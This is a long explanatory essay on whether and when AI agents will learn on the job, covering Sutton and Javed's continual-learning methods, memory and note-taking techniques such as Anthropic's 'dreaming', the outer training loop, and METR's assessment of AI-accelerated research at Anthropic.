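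Alpöge used Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5 to find a three-dimensional map that meets the Jacobian conjecture's condition but can't be reversed. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026) checked the counterexample by computer in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*.

Alpöge wasn't testing how models learn, so applying his result to Byrnes's argument is an inference. But the counterexample refutes the simplest version of the claim, that a model with fixed weights can only return what people have already written.

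An AI system took 88 hours to solve the Millennium Prize problem that Patel cited, so its later work probably relied on results from earlier in the search that were in nobody's training data. If the system's weights stayed fixed, it must have read those results as text, which would mean that models can build on new material in their context, at least to some extent. But mathematicians had already stated the problem in familiar terms, and a long search is not the same as mastering an unfamiliar body of concepts, which Byrnes says a model with fixed weights can't do.

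The Jacobian counterexample doesn't show such mastery either. Claude's training data included polynomials and determinants, and the counterexample came with no new theory. In *Jacobian Conjecture*, Zepeda-Rodriguez, Kreinovich and Nguyen complain that the AI gave no explanation. They found simple properties that account for which combinations of variables appear in the counterexample, but could not explain the coefficients.

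Claude also did not retain what it had found. A couple of days after Alpöge's discovery, Cook (2026), in *Locally everywhere does not imply everywhere*, described asking Claude what most mathematicians had believed before the counterexample. Claude answered that the conjecture was still open and that nobody had found a counterexample. A web search would have corrected the mistake, but the discovery had not changed Claude's weights, so Claude could not remember it as a mathematician would.

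The counterexample also contradicts a general claim by Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning. About a month earlier, in June 2026, he had argued that generative AI can't judge its own output and is therefore incapable of real discovery, according to The Decoder's *Turing Award winner Rich Sutton founds Oak Lab to build AI agents*. He makes a more defensible claim in a podcast interview, Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*. He points out that in mathematics and in games such as Go, the rules for getting from one position to the next are already known. Most of life has no such rules, so a system has to learn for itself what its actions will lead to. Sutton thinks AI can't yet learn a model of the world and then plan with it.

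### A world too big to store

Sutton left Keen Technologies in July 2026 to start Oak Lab with his former student Khurram Javed, according to The Next Web's *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab* (2026). The Next Web reports that their methods learn from each moment of experience as it arrives, without storing or replaying it.

Sutton and Javed base the work on the big world hypothesis, the idea that the world is far more complex than any agent, if only because it contains other agents. Whatever an agent knows is therefore a rough approximation, and the agent does best if it fits that approximation to the part of the world it is in and refits it when it moves. More computing power won't remove the need to refit, since the other agents get more of it too. *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) contrasts this with the platonic representation hypothesis, the idea that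 large networks trained on different data converge on the same picture of reality. If that is right, an agent with broad enough training could cope with the real world without learning any more.

The wholesaler example gives some support to both. The agent arrived knowing bookkeeping, which is much the same everywhere, but no training run could have included a discount that a supplier will invent next month. The big world hypothesis is a persuasive reason to keep learning, but it doesn't settle where to store what is learned, and a note is enough to record a discount. Javed bases his case for changing the weights on deeper adjustments. He describes people who lose the sense of where their limbs are and at first can't walk, but who learn to walk again over two or three years by watching their feet.

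Javed says what stops today's models from learning like this is "absolutely an algorithmic gap". Updating a whole model on a single example causes catastrophic forgetting. The coding company Cursor avoids this by collecting data from many users and updating the model once on the whole batch. Javed accepts this as continual learning, but the method can't teach one customer's copy something only that customer needs.

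He and Sutton propose two changes. The first replaces the single step size α with a separate one for every weight:

wᵢ ← wᵢ + αᵢ · δ · gᵢ

The network learns the step sizes as well as the weights. A weight that matters for tax would get a tiny αᵢ, so a correction about pallets would hardly move it. Standard training methods such as Adam also adjust the step from weight to weight, but they do it by a rule of thumb, as Degris, Javed and colleagues point out in *Step-size Optimization for Continual Learning* (2024). Sutton's older method, IDBD, raises a weight's step size when new corrections agree with recent ones and lowers it when they cancel out, as corrections to random noise tend to do. Oak Lab's first research post extends the idea to neural networks. The Next Web reported that in the lab's tests, the new version learned the real pattern where standard training fitted the noise.

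The other change is to keep adding fresh parts to the network. In *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia, Sutton and colleagues (2024) showed why this might be necessary. They trained image-recognition networks on a long series of small tasks, each requiring the network to tell two kinds of picture apart. The networks got up to 88% right on early tasks. By the 2,000th task they had lost much of their ability to learn, and many did about as badly as a network with no hidden layers. In another experiment, a simulated ant got better at walking for about 3 million training steps, then got worse. By 20 million steps it was failing every time, although its surroundings hadn't changed. Most of the units in its network had stopped responding.

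The proposed remedy, continual backpropagation, is ordinary training that also resets a tiny share of the least-used units to random values at each step, which gives the network fresh units to learn with. It kept the image networks learning, and the ant too when combined with a mild penalty on large weights.

The evidence for this remedy is good but narrower than Sutton's claims for it. Loss of plasticity means losing the ability to learn new things, which is a different problem from catastrophic forgetting. Dohare and colleagues kept training on the old material in one of their main experiments so that forgetting wouldn't affect the result. Sutton nonetheless calls catastrophic forgetting "totally curable" by combining per-weight step sizes with continual backpropagation, but he and Javed have yet to demonstrate that combination in a large language model. On the image tasks, the familiar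 penalty on large weights was enough by itself to keep networks improving over at least 5,000 tasks, so part of the problem may need no new algorithm.

Sutton hopes to have much better continual deep learning in "the next couple years", but that is only the second of twelve steps in the research plan he set out in 2022. The second half of the plan concerns how an agent forms its own abstractions. *The Oak Architecture*, his summary of the intended design, has the agent create these abstractions continually and use them to plan. Javed adds that developers couldn't simply apply the new methods to an existing model, because a network has to learn its step sizes along with everything else. They would have to train a new model from scratch. He expects results to get worse before they get better, which large companies with products to sell may not tolerate.

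Oak Lab's most publicised goal is a trillion-parameter agent that runs on 20 watts, about as much as a brain uses. Javed thinks this is possible in five to ten years. His estimate is little evidence of when the continual learning gap will close, because an agent that learned as well as the clerk would be worth having even if it used a hundred times as much power.

### Learning to learn over many lifetimes

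In *Why AI systems don't learn and what to do about it* (2026), Dupoux, LeCun and Malik expect the continual learning gap to take much longer to close. They observe that AI companies rely on engineers to direct a model's learning by choosing the data, deciding when the model should learn by prediction and when by trial and error, and judging whether the training worked. A toddler with a new toy directs their own learning, and may watch another child play with the toy, then try it, then ask for help.

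The proposed design has three parts. System A learns to predict what will happen next by observing. System B learns what works by acting. System M decides which of them should be learning, and from what. It monitors simple signals such as uncertainty and prediction error, and opens or closes the connections between A, B and a store of memories. For example, if an agent's predictions about one supplier keep failing, System M might have System A study that supplier's old invoices.

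Each part depends on the others, so none can be built first. Dupoux and colleagues borrow a solution from evolution, in which an inner process of learning runs inside an outer process of selection:

(A₀, B₀, M) = Init(φ)

(Aᵢ₊₁, Bᵢ₊₁) = Update(M, Aᵢ, Bᵢ, Env)

The "genes", φ, specify how the agent starts out. During the agent's life, A and B change as it interacts with the environment, Env, while M stays fixed. At the end of its life, a score measures how well the agent did, and the outer process adjusts φ to improve the next generation.

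Each lifetime therefore provides only one data point about φ. Dupoux and colleagues think the search would take millions of simulated lives, each with millions of events to learn from. A million lives with a million events each would give a trillion events, no more than the number of tokens in a large model's training data. But that text already exists, while the lives would have to be simulated in realistic worlds that run faster than real time. The lives can run in parallel, but the events within each must happen in order.

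Byrnes suggests that such a search would be slow, because even the ambitious searches for learning algorithms that he knows of choose among options that about 100 bits can specify, far less than the code of a full learning algorithm would need. He expects someone to write the algorithm eventually instead, but gives no date. It could take decades or arrive next year, and the blogger Scott Alexander has argued that needing a new paradigm doesn't by itself imply a long wait.

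Dupoux and colleagues put fully autonomous learning, across a broad range of subjects, "probably decades away". Such a system would be close to a child, which learns to see, walk and talk from raw experience. The wholesaler's agent can already read, though, and it would close much of the gap if it could choose what to learn from its own invoices and retain what it learned. Dupoux and colleagues also note that scientists, engineers and students do the work of System M in today's AI. If AI systems took over that work, a model could start to direct its own learning without anyone having evolved a System M, and an estimate of decades based on simulated lifetimes would no longer apply.

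## The case that existing methods are nearly enough

Several people at AI companies think that closing the gap will take neither millions of simulated lives nor a new learning algorithm. In a podcast interview released on 30 July 2025, the host put Patel's complaint to the best known of them, Dario Amodei (transcribed in The Singju Post, 2025). Amodei saw some evidence that continual learning was "not as difficult as it seems" and would "fall to scale, plus a slightly different way of thinking about things". He compared it to reasoning, which had looked like a fundamental obstacle two years earlier, before reinforcement learning overcame it.

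Amodei was more specific in February 2026, when he told Patel that broad training and in-context learning together "may just be enough" to produce his country of geniuses. He also saw a good chance of solving learning on the job within a year or two. Patel asked when an AI would match a human video editor with six months' experience. Amodei gave roughly even odds that it would happen in one to three years, and at least a 95% chance that it would happen within ten.

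Amodei makes two claims. The first is that the gap may not matter much. He imagines ten million Nobel prize winners who can't absorb any new information, and expects that they would still make many breakthroughs in biology. That may be true, but it has no bearing on when the gap will close. The second claim does bear on timing, and the precedent of reasoning gives it modest support. Reasoning looked like a fundamental obstacle and still yielded to a simple idea, though this doesn't help anyone recognise the next such obstacle in advance.

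Nathan Lambert, who doubts that progress will lead to general superintelligence, is more confident than Amodei on this point. He expects scaling up present systems to produce something indistinguishable from human learning, and Transformer quotes him calling continual learning "the ultimate algorithmic nerd snipe", a puzzle so attractive that it distracts researchers from useful work. In No Priors' *The 2026 AI Forecast* (2025), a podcast episode from 19 December, Sholto Douglas predicted that continual learning would be solved in a satisfying way in 2026.

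### A coding agent's week

Harrington, Saxena and colleagues observe in *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) that the field now largely treats continual learning as a problem of managing the context. For example, suppose the wholesaler has a coding agent write the program that matches deliveries to invoices. The agent's weights will be the same on Friday as on Monday, so anything it learns has to be saved as text.

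On Monday morning the agent reads the existing code and the warehouse manuals into its context, where it can consult their exact text. It also picks up things that nobody has written down, such as that the program should record quantities in boxes because the warehouse scanners can't read pallet labels, and that some tests fail around noon, when another program resets the test database.

A longer context would let the agent keep more of this. Leading models could read about 2,000 tokens at once in 2020 and 128,000 by 2023, and by January 2026 several could read one or two million. Amodei thinks reaching 100 million words, roughly what a person hears in a lifetime, is only an engineering problem. Developers would have to train models on contexts that long and find enough computer memory for the intermediate results a model stores for every token.

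Even a context of 100 million words might not be enough, because agents get through text much faster than people do. *Prosaic Continual Learning*, a February 2026 LessWrong post, imagines an agent that does ten tasks a day and uses 500,000 tokens on each. At that rate, 100 million words, or about 130 million tokens, would fill up in 26 days.

By Monday afternoon the coding agent's context is full. The harness has the model summarise the session and continue from the summary, a step called compaction. In Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, the summary keeps design decisions, unresolved bugs and implementation details but drops redundant tool output, according to *Anthropic Context Engineering*. The agent also gets back the five files it used most recently. The decision about boxes is therefore kept, but the clue that the failures came at noon is lost because it was in the long printouts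 of test results.

Closing the session would delete the summary too, so the agent first adds to its memory file, a short text that the harness loads at the start of every session. These files typically hold the project's structure, its coding conventions and a list of things not to do, according to alexop.dev. On Tuesday the agent records quantities as numbers of boxes without being reminded. But it wrote down the rule without the reason, so if the warehouse buys better scanners, the agent won't realise that the rule no longer applies.

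Longer documents stay on disk, and the harness retrieves passages from them by searching for text that matches the task and copying the best matches into the context. This lets the agent use far more text than the context could hold. But retrieval only helps if something prompts the right search, and an agent that thinks its own code is making the tests fail has no reason to look up the database's timetable.

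On Wednesday the agent works out how to add a new supplier and saves the steps as a skill, a folder of instructions and scripts that it opens only when a task needs them. Adding the next supplier then takes minutes. But the skill may omit the two failed attempts that explain why the steps come in that order.

Developers can also train a model to manage its own context. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* describes a method called Context-Folding, in which the model opens a side branch for part of a job and later replaces everything in the branch with a short summary. This can make the active context ten times smaller. For example, an agent might read fifty files in a branch to find out why a report runs slowly, and return with three sentences. If the summary leaves out an unrelated error in one of those files, the agent will have to discover it again.

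All these methods require the agent to choose what to keep before it knows what it will need. Anthropic's *The components of agent memory* (2026) identifies this as the central difficulty and proposes "dreaming", in which a model rereads the records of past work between sessions and uses hindsight to correct and reorganise the notes. On Saturday, the coding agent's harness could give the model the week's full transcripts, including Monday's test results. The model might then notice that the failures always came at noon and record this in the memory file.

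### What better notes achieve

Qubit's *Az Anthropic álmodni tanítja az AI-modelljeit, hogy kijavítsák a saját emlékeiket* (2026) describes how Anthropic tested its models' note-taking on the video game Pokémon Red, in which players earn badges as they progress. In about 10,000 steps, an older model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, filled 413 files with nearly a million characters and won one badge. Its notes went out of date quickly, and at one point it spent 17 steps in a row creating and deleting files without making a move. Claude Fable 5 won four badges with ten files and about 43,000 characters. It recorded strategies and rules it had worked out, and left out things like its position, which it could read from the screen.

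Fable 5 is also a much better player, so its badges don't measure the value of its notes. A second experiment is more informative because only the notes changed. Claude had to cross a cave system from west to east. It had noted that a building at the western entrance stood on the eastern side, so each time it left the building it believed it had already crossed. It fell from the same ledge three times and then walked back to the previous town. Anthropic then ran dreaming on the notes, and the model compared them with the transcript and corrected the mistake. With the corrected note, Claude crossed the cave and reached the next city in just under 2,000 steps.

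Dreaming worked here because the transcript contained the right answer. It would help Patel's video editor less, because no transcript records what an audience likes, and the editor has to infer it from scattered reactions.

### Douglas's forecast after a year

Anthropic released dreaming, a Claude feature, to a limited group of developers in May 2026. The Decoder's *Claude's new "Dreaming" feature is designed to let AI agents learn* explains that it uses an agent's stored memory and up to 100 past sessions to build a new memory without duplicates or outdated entries, leaving the original intact. Techzine's *Anthropic introduces "dreaming" for Claude Managed Agents* reports that it can also find patterns across several agents, and that developers can review the changes before they take effect. At a developer event, Anthropic advertised a session on how memory and dreaming turn agents into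 "self-learning systems".

Whether this meets Douglas's forecast depends on the standard. If an agent only has to remember last week's work and do somewhat better because of it, the forecast has largely come true. Anthropic briefly reports clear gains from memory on a test of database questions. If an agent has to match a new employee, the forecast looks wrong, with less than a month of 2026 left. Patel still can't use GPT-6 as his video editor, and the best agent Zhao and colleagues tested completed under half the levels of their exam.

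A fair test would use a real job that depends on facts no training run could have included. The agent would work at it for several months without anyone tidying its notes. Researchers would then compare it with a fresh copy of the same model, given the firm's original documents but none of the experience. The difference in their performance would be the learning gain. The agent would pass if it had gained about as much as a person who started on the same day, without getting worse at anything it could do before.

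By design, this test doesn't measure how the agent learns. By contrast, a small prediction market, *Will there by a major breakthrough in LLM continual learning before 2027?*, required a major conceptual advance and excluded improvements that come simply from scaling. In September 2025, traders put the chance at 40%. If Amodei is right that scaling will mostly solve the problem, the gap could close completely and the market would still resolve to "no".

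Patel predicted that 2026 would bring real progress, but well short of human learning. That forecast has held up better than Douglas's. Amodei's "year or two" runs until early 2028, so it's too soon to judge his.

### A shortage of examples

If notes are the answer, the remaining weakness is that models are not yet very good at writing and using them. One explanation is that their training data contains few examples of anyone learning. Most published text is finished work, such as a correct proof in a textbook or a working program in a code library. The failed attempts, the supervisor's comments and the better attempt a month later rarely appear together in one document. A model trained to predict such text therefore gets far more practice at doing a task well than at learning to do it.

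On this view, developers could teach the skill as they have taught others. They could collect records of a first attempt, the feedback on it, and a later attempt at a related task, then train models to continue such records. Agents' transcripts would be an obvious source. Byrnes would object that a model might copy the improved work in the records without gaining the ability to improve, as he suspects happened with algorithm distillation.

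Reinforcement learning gets round part of this objection, because it rewards the model for what its notes achieve and doesn't require it to imitate anyone. *When Memories Get Good* sketches how this could work. A model does a task and writes notes. Fresh copies of the model then receive the notes and attempt further tasks. In simplified form, the reward is

R = S₁ + S₂ + … + Sₙ − λ · m

Here each S is a fresh copy's score on one task, m is the length of the notes, and λ sets how heavily length counts against them. Training on this reward improves how the model both writes and reads notes. Most of the later tasks should resemble the first, but the post suggests making about one in ten completely different, so that the model also learns when to ignore its notes. In the pallet case, the note "multiply by 48" would raise the score on one supplier's invoices but lower it on all the others, while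 "check each supplier's units" would help with all of them.

The author had not run the experiment. Anthropic's results suggest that the underlying skill is improving, whatever the cause. According to *Anthropic 揭秘 Claude 智能体记忆架构* (杨, 2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 responded to wrong answers on the database test by saving unchecked guesses. Claude Opus 5 was the first model to work out why it had failed, test the explanation, and save the verified rule. Telling models to record only their failures made memory less useful, which suggests that developers will do better by training this judgement than by writing rules for it.

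Long sequences of tasks take a lot of compute to train on. At 500,000 tokens a task, a sequence of ten uses 5 million tokens to produce one reward, and a thousand parallel attempts use 5 billion. Suitable tasks are also hard to find. Patel, in *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, argues that a task has to be "grindable" as well as easy to score, meaning that thousands of copies of an agent can attempt it from an identical starting point, as they can with coding tasks. Buying something on Amazon is easy to score, but Amazon would block a thousand agents practising on its checkout, so developers have to build imitation websites. Nobody can build an imitation of winning an election or running a company for five years.

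Optimists answer that once a model has acquired a general ability to learn in software, that ability will carry over to jobs that can't be simulated. Patel calls this an open empirical question and sees a reason for doubt in Amodei's remark to him that models trained on short contexts may do worse on long ones. If practice doesn't transfer reliably from short tasks to long ones of the same kind, Patel sees less reason to expect it to transfer from office tasks to building a business.

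### From many copies to the next model

A laboratory can also put experience into the weights without updating any model while it's in use. It collects records from thousands of deployed copies and adds the useful records to the next model's training data. Amodei described this idea in 2025 as an inner loop, in which an agent learns within one episode of work, and an outer loop, in which it learns across episodes.

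Companies already sell tools for the outer loop. Datawizz (2026) describes how its product would work for a customer support model. If an employee edits a suggested reply, the edit becomes an example of what people prefer. If a customer reopens a case, the original answer counts as a failure. The developer trains on these examples and tests the updated model on real requests before releasing it. Datawizz lists risks including misleading signals, too much weight on recent requests, and the loss of existing abilities.

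Patel thinks the large laboratories are wasting most of this material. He estimates that they use 30 to 50% of their computing power to run models for users, and that almost none of that work improves the models. He compares such a model to a brilliant graduate student who is never allowed to take an internship.

The outer loop is slow, and its delay is easy to estimate. Suppose a laboratory releases a model at regular intervals of R. Each model includes all the experience collected up to the moment its preparation begins, and preparation, meaning training and safety testing, takes P. An experience waits R/2 on average for the next preparation to begin, and then P for the release:

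average delay = R/2 + P

longest delay = R + P

| Time between releases | Time to prepare each one | Average delay | Longest delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 3 months | 6 months | 9 months |
| 2 months | 1 month | 2 months | 3 months |
| 1 week | 1 day | 4½ days | 8 days |

With a release every two months, an agent that does ten tasks a day will do about 600 more before an average lesson reaches its weights, while a human clerk can absorb a lesson after a night's sleep. More frequent releases help only until most of the delay comes from preparing each release, which includes safety testing that a laboratory can't shorten indefinitely.

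Notes can cover the wait for the next model. *When Memories Get Good* gives the example of a model with a million-token context that needs half of it for the task in hand, leaving 500,000 tokens for memories. If the model does ten tasks a day and each adds 1,000 tokens of notes, the space lasts 50 days. By then the next model is ready to take over the notes, condense them and delete whatever it knows without them. For the space to last through the three-month delay in the table, the model would have to keep its notes to about 5,500 tokens a day, which is still several thousand words. According to the post, if the interval between models shrank to a day or an hour, this would be continual learning in the full sense.

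That works for lessons that many customers share. It wouldn't work for the founder's pricing scheme, because the wholesaler doesn't want its competitors' agents to know it. The firm could pay for a private version of the model, but models are cheap to run because many users share one set of weights. Patel estimated on the Dwarkesh Podcast that a large company could run its own version efficiently, while a single user might get less than a hundredth as much out of the same computing power. A small firm would therefore have to keep its secrets in its notes.

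### Can notes add anything new?

*Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* raises the main objection to relying on notes. In-context learning probably works with concepts a model already has, so stored text can help the model recombine them but can't give it new ones. Byrnes makes a stronger version of this argument with his linear algebra textbook example.

People who expect existing methods to suffice reply that most jobs don't require new concepts. *When Memories Get Good* distinguishes having the right information from being more intelligent. A new employee mainly lacks information, such as whom to ask and what the customer prefers, and notes can supply that. Greater intelligence can come from the next model. The post points out that adults don't become more intelligent at work either, since the ability to reason about unfamiliar problems declines after early adulthood.

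The comparison leaves out the most valuable thing adults gain, which is knowledge and skill. The post concedes in a footnote that these keep growing. This growth makes an editor with six months' experience better than a new one, and the open question is how much of what the editor has learned can be written down.

Amodei's best example is programming. A new engineer may need six months to understand a large body of code, whereas a model can read it into its context and start work. He says customers rarely complain that Claude lacks a year's experience at their company. Patel replies that programmers are unusual because their work leaves a nearly complete written record. He also argues that people compress what they learn, and that this helps them generalise in a way that keeping more and more exact records would not.

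Employers could measure this for any job without using AI. The wholesaler could give the clerk's notebook and all the firm's files to an equally qualified stranger and see how well the stranger did on the first morning. If the stranger did nearly as well as the clerk, an agent with good notes should be able to do the same. If the stranger needed another six months, better note-taking alone probably wouldn't close the gap for that job.

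## The case that AI will do the research

If notes aren't enough, someone will have to find a method that is, and many forecasters now expect AI systems to do much of the searching. On this view, slow progress on forgetting since 1989 is a poor guide to the next few years, because laboratories will soon get through far more research in a year than they used to. Kokotajlo took this position in 2025, and Patel came round to most of it in November 2026, the month in which the AI Futures Project moved its forecast for AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to 2027. OpenAI says it is making strong progress towards building an AI researcher by March 2028, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

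To close the continual learning gap, AI has to speed up research by a useful amount, and outsiders have begun to measure how much it does. It also has to help find a better way of learning while it still learns badly itself, and it is much harder to establish whether it can.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The best measurement so far comes from METR, the evaluator whose findings helped change Patel's mind. METR's staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that Anthropic gave them data on training, computing power and the test results of unreleased models, and let them interview its employees.

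METR measured progress mainly with AECI, Anthropic's version of an index that combines results on many benchmarks into a single score. Since October 2025, Anthropic's scores had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true figure could be as low as 1.3 or as high as 3. Greenblatt, who follows the subject closely, had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for 2026, according to Zvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

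METR was confident that the acceleration did not come from faster growth in training compute, and guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of it. Taken literally, this guess implies that without AI's help, Anthropic would have progressed about 1.2 times as fast as before, instead of twice as fast.

Anthropic's researchers mostly used the models as assistants. AI was not yet making highly significant contributions entirely by itself, although METR saw signs that autonomous work would soon matter more. In September, Anthropic had estimated that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development work in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. Both findings can be true, because Claude could lead a quarter of the work without making a highly significant contribution. People still supervised Claude, and Anthropic based the estimate on ratings by its own models, so the steep rise is better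 evidence than the exact share.

Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information from METR's report, and it removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that this makes the work harder to check. He argued, in a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), that revealing exactly what drives the speed-up would show other companies how to go faster. Researchers at both organisations were unsure how to fit the hidden evidence together. Readers can see the benchmark index behind the doubling, but not most of METR's other evidence for it or its reasons for crediting AI. They largely have to trust METR's judgement on both.

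### Other explanations for the doubling

Large-scale reasoning training could also explain Anthropic's acceleration, without any help from AI. The blogger nostalgebraist suggests this in a comment on METR's findings in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread that began in 2024. The comment notes that OpenAI's rate of progress also roughly doubled in mid-to-late 2024, when it introduced models trained to reason at length. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found an acceleration around then on three of its four measures. AI agents were too weak in 2024 to have caused it. Anthropic's progress didn't speed up until late 2025, and then by a similar amount. Each company had therefore sped up once, Anthropic a year later than OpenAI.

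METR's account is consistent with part of this. METR accepts that causes other than AI probably contributed to the change in late 2025, and it attributes most of the acceleration to AI only as of October 2026. A one-off gain from reasoning training could have started the faster trend, and AI assistance could have sustained it. METR also saw results from unreleased models and other internal evidence that nostalgebraist did not see. But the size of the acceleration also depends on which models are compared. When METR included models from all developers, it got 1.4 instead of 1.9, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

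Chan and Huamani report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR warned the acceleration might be limited to tasks a program or language model can grade, and might not extend to "messy" ones. The writer Ramez Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that internal data from OpenAI and Google already show this difference between gradable and messy tasks. He finds that the length of real tasks OpenAI's models complete 80% of the time grew much more slowly between June and October than popular forecasts imply. His data come from different companies, so they don't contradict METR's estimate for Anthropic, but they are a reason not to apply it to every kind of work.

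Benchmarks of this sort usually have a model start each task with no memory of the earlier ones. Scores on the index could therefore rise twice as fast while an agent learned no more from a month at the wholesaler than it did a year earlier. The doubling shows that Anthropic is getting better at building models, but it matters for continual learning only if the same faster research can be applied to that problem.

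### Why doubled progress means much faster researchers

Ajeya Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that a doubling of overall progress is more impressive than it sounds. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment. Her reasoning starts from the fact that models improve both through better algorithms and through more training compute. Written as growth rates,

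g = a + c

Here g is overall progress, a is the part that comes from algorithms, and c is the part that comes from training compute. If c stays as it was, then doubling g requires algorithmic progress to speed up by a factor of

k = 2 + c/a

If compute previously contributed 50% to 100% as much as algorithms, k is between 2.5 and 3, which matches Cotra's figure. She widens the range to 2–3 because both the size of the acceleration and AI's share of it are uncertain.

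Researchers need computing power for experiments as well as time to think and write code. In a simple model that gives labour and experiments equal weight, algorithmic progress grows with the square root of labour. The factor k therefore has to be squared, so AI must do the equivalent of making researchers four to nine times faster. Researchers also make the easiest discoveries first, and faster progress uses these up sooner. Allowing for this, Cotra settles on a speed-up of about ten times, though she calls the figure very uncertain.

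Anthropic's staff gave a similar figure in informal polls. Those who used the best internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive on average. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence, because people answered with little thought and because a gain in one person's productivity isn't the same as a gain in the company's.

A tenfold speed-up of researchers would be remarkable, but it might not apply equally to every part of their work. Thomas Kwa considers what happens if faster coding can't make up for the rest of a researcher's job. Suppose coding takes half of the time. Making it ten times faster then speeds up the whole job by

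1 / (½ + ½ × 1/10) ≈ 1.8

Even if code could be written instantly, output would at most double. A commenter on Kwa's post said that easier coding lets people test more product ideas more quickly, but doesn't raise the share that turn out to be good. Searching for a new learning algorithm probably involves less routine coding, and more deciding what to try, than the average job at Anthropic. If so, it would gain less from AI than Cotra's average.

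### OpenAI's falling loss

OpenAI has released a measure that comes closer to the quality of the underlying models. It is the models' loss, or prediction error, after pretraining, the first and longest stage of training:

L = −(1/n) × Σ log p(xᵢ)

Here p(xᵢ) is the probability the model gave to the token that came next, and n is the number of tokens in the test. *Perplexity and Intelligence*, by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, reports the losses of the company's models since GPT-3.5 on OpenAI's own code. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. The model that began producing the company's groundbreaking results in mathematics scored about 0.76. If these figures use natural logarithms, as is usual, the typical probability of the correct token rose from 37% for GPT-3.5 to 47% for that model.

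METR fitted two straight lines to the pretraining loss data. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, report that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. A fall of 0.1 would take about four and a half years at the earlier rate and less than eight months at the later one.

Much of the change probably had little to do with AI doing research. OpenAI attributes it mostly to long-term research and investment in computing power, and only in smaller part to automation. A LessWrong user, gw (2026), suggests a possible history in *gw's Shortform*. In this account, OpenAI failed for two years to make its pretraining runs bigger, then in about March 2026 combined two years of research in a model codenamed Spud. After that, it could quickly scale up with computing power it already had.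 Gw doesn't claim to know that this is right, but it fits OpenAI's explanation. It would mean that the sevenfold acceleration came partly from applying two years of accumulated research at once, which can't happen every year.

The measurement has weaknesses. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Zvi reports that the researcher Toby Ord suspects the curve's shape is an artefact. Zvi doubts this, but notes that OpenAI tested its models on only a small amount of text. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Jared Kaplan (2026) replied to OpenAI with Anthropic's own loss curve. He points out that loss does not reflect what models later learn through reinforcement learning.

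Loss doesn't measure continual learning either, since a model can predict code very well and still remember nothing from yesterday. But Pachocki observes that new abilities have appeared as loss fell, including GPT-3's in-context learning, and that nobody could predict which ability would appear at which level. He expects more surprises when loss reaches 0.68 to 0.70. A much better ability to learn from notes might be one of them, but the loss curve gives no particular reason to expect it.

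Pachocki thinks a sudden run of fundamental advances in pretraining, like the one his colleagues saw in mathematics, is conceivable as soon as 2027. He concedes that deep learning relies more on experiments than mathematics does, but says it has a long history of simple ideas that people overlooked for years. If the missing piece of continual learning is another simple idea, a system that can try a great many ideas might well find it.

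### The circularity objection

Suppose a laboratory gives the wholesaler's agent the job of finding a better update rule, U. In its first week it tries forty ideas, and nearly all fail. A human researcher who had spent months on the same forty would have a sense of which failures were bad luck and which measurements to distrust, and would know that one of the failed ideas deserved another month. That judgment would improve everything she tried next, whereas the agent starts its second week with a file of notes and the same weights as before.

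The circularity objection is a general form of this argument. Finding a new learning algorithm is a long research project with no agreed route to the answer. Success depends on judgement, which researchers acquire through experience. Present agents are poor at learning from experience, which is the gap they are supposed to close, so someone else has to close it before they can do this research.

Patel relied on this argument in December 2025. If it is sound, AI could make every other part of AI research ten times faster and continual learning would not be solved any sooner, because people would still have to solve it at the speed they think of new ideas.

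The conclusion doesn't strictly follow, because a process can produce an ability it doesn't have. Evolution produced brains that learn within a lifetime, without any understanding or memory of its failures. But it needed an enormous number of lives, and no laboratory has the resources to search that blindly. A more careful version of the objection is that agents that learn badly from their failures will need many more attempts than people would. Whether they can compensate depends on how quickly and cheaply they can make those attempts.

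### Many copies, notes and checks

People who expect AI to close the gap reply that a research organisation can learn even if its members don't. The laboratory can give the notes on the forty failed ideas to ten thousand copies of the agent, so that none of them retries those ideas. An agent that can't tell which ideas are promising can test them all, because a computer can score the results. Human researchers can supply the judgement the agents lack by reading the best results and choosing the next direction. Every few months the laboratory can train a new model on the records of the work, so that some of the experience ends up in the weights.

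The Millennium Prize result shows that this can work for some hard problems. The arrangement also resembles what METR found at Anthropic, where people direct the research and AI does a growing part of the labour. Human direction weakens the objection considerably, because the agents no longer have to find the algorithm unaided. But the research can then go only as fast as people can supply the judgement.

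The reply depends heavily on having a good check. A program can verify a proof regardless of why anyone believed it, and researchers can tell whether a new training method is faster by timing it. Checking a method of continual learning takes longer. Someone has to let a system work for the equivalent of several months, see whether it has become better at the job, and check that it hasn't got worse at anything else. Because agents work faster than people, a simulated workplace could fit those months into days, but only for jobs that can be simulated.

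A laboratory could use shorter tests, such as Patel's unfamiliar video games, and run thousands of them at once. But if the methods that did best on these tests did little for invoices, a researcher with good judgement would have to notice, and the checks were meant to remove the need for that judgement.

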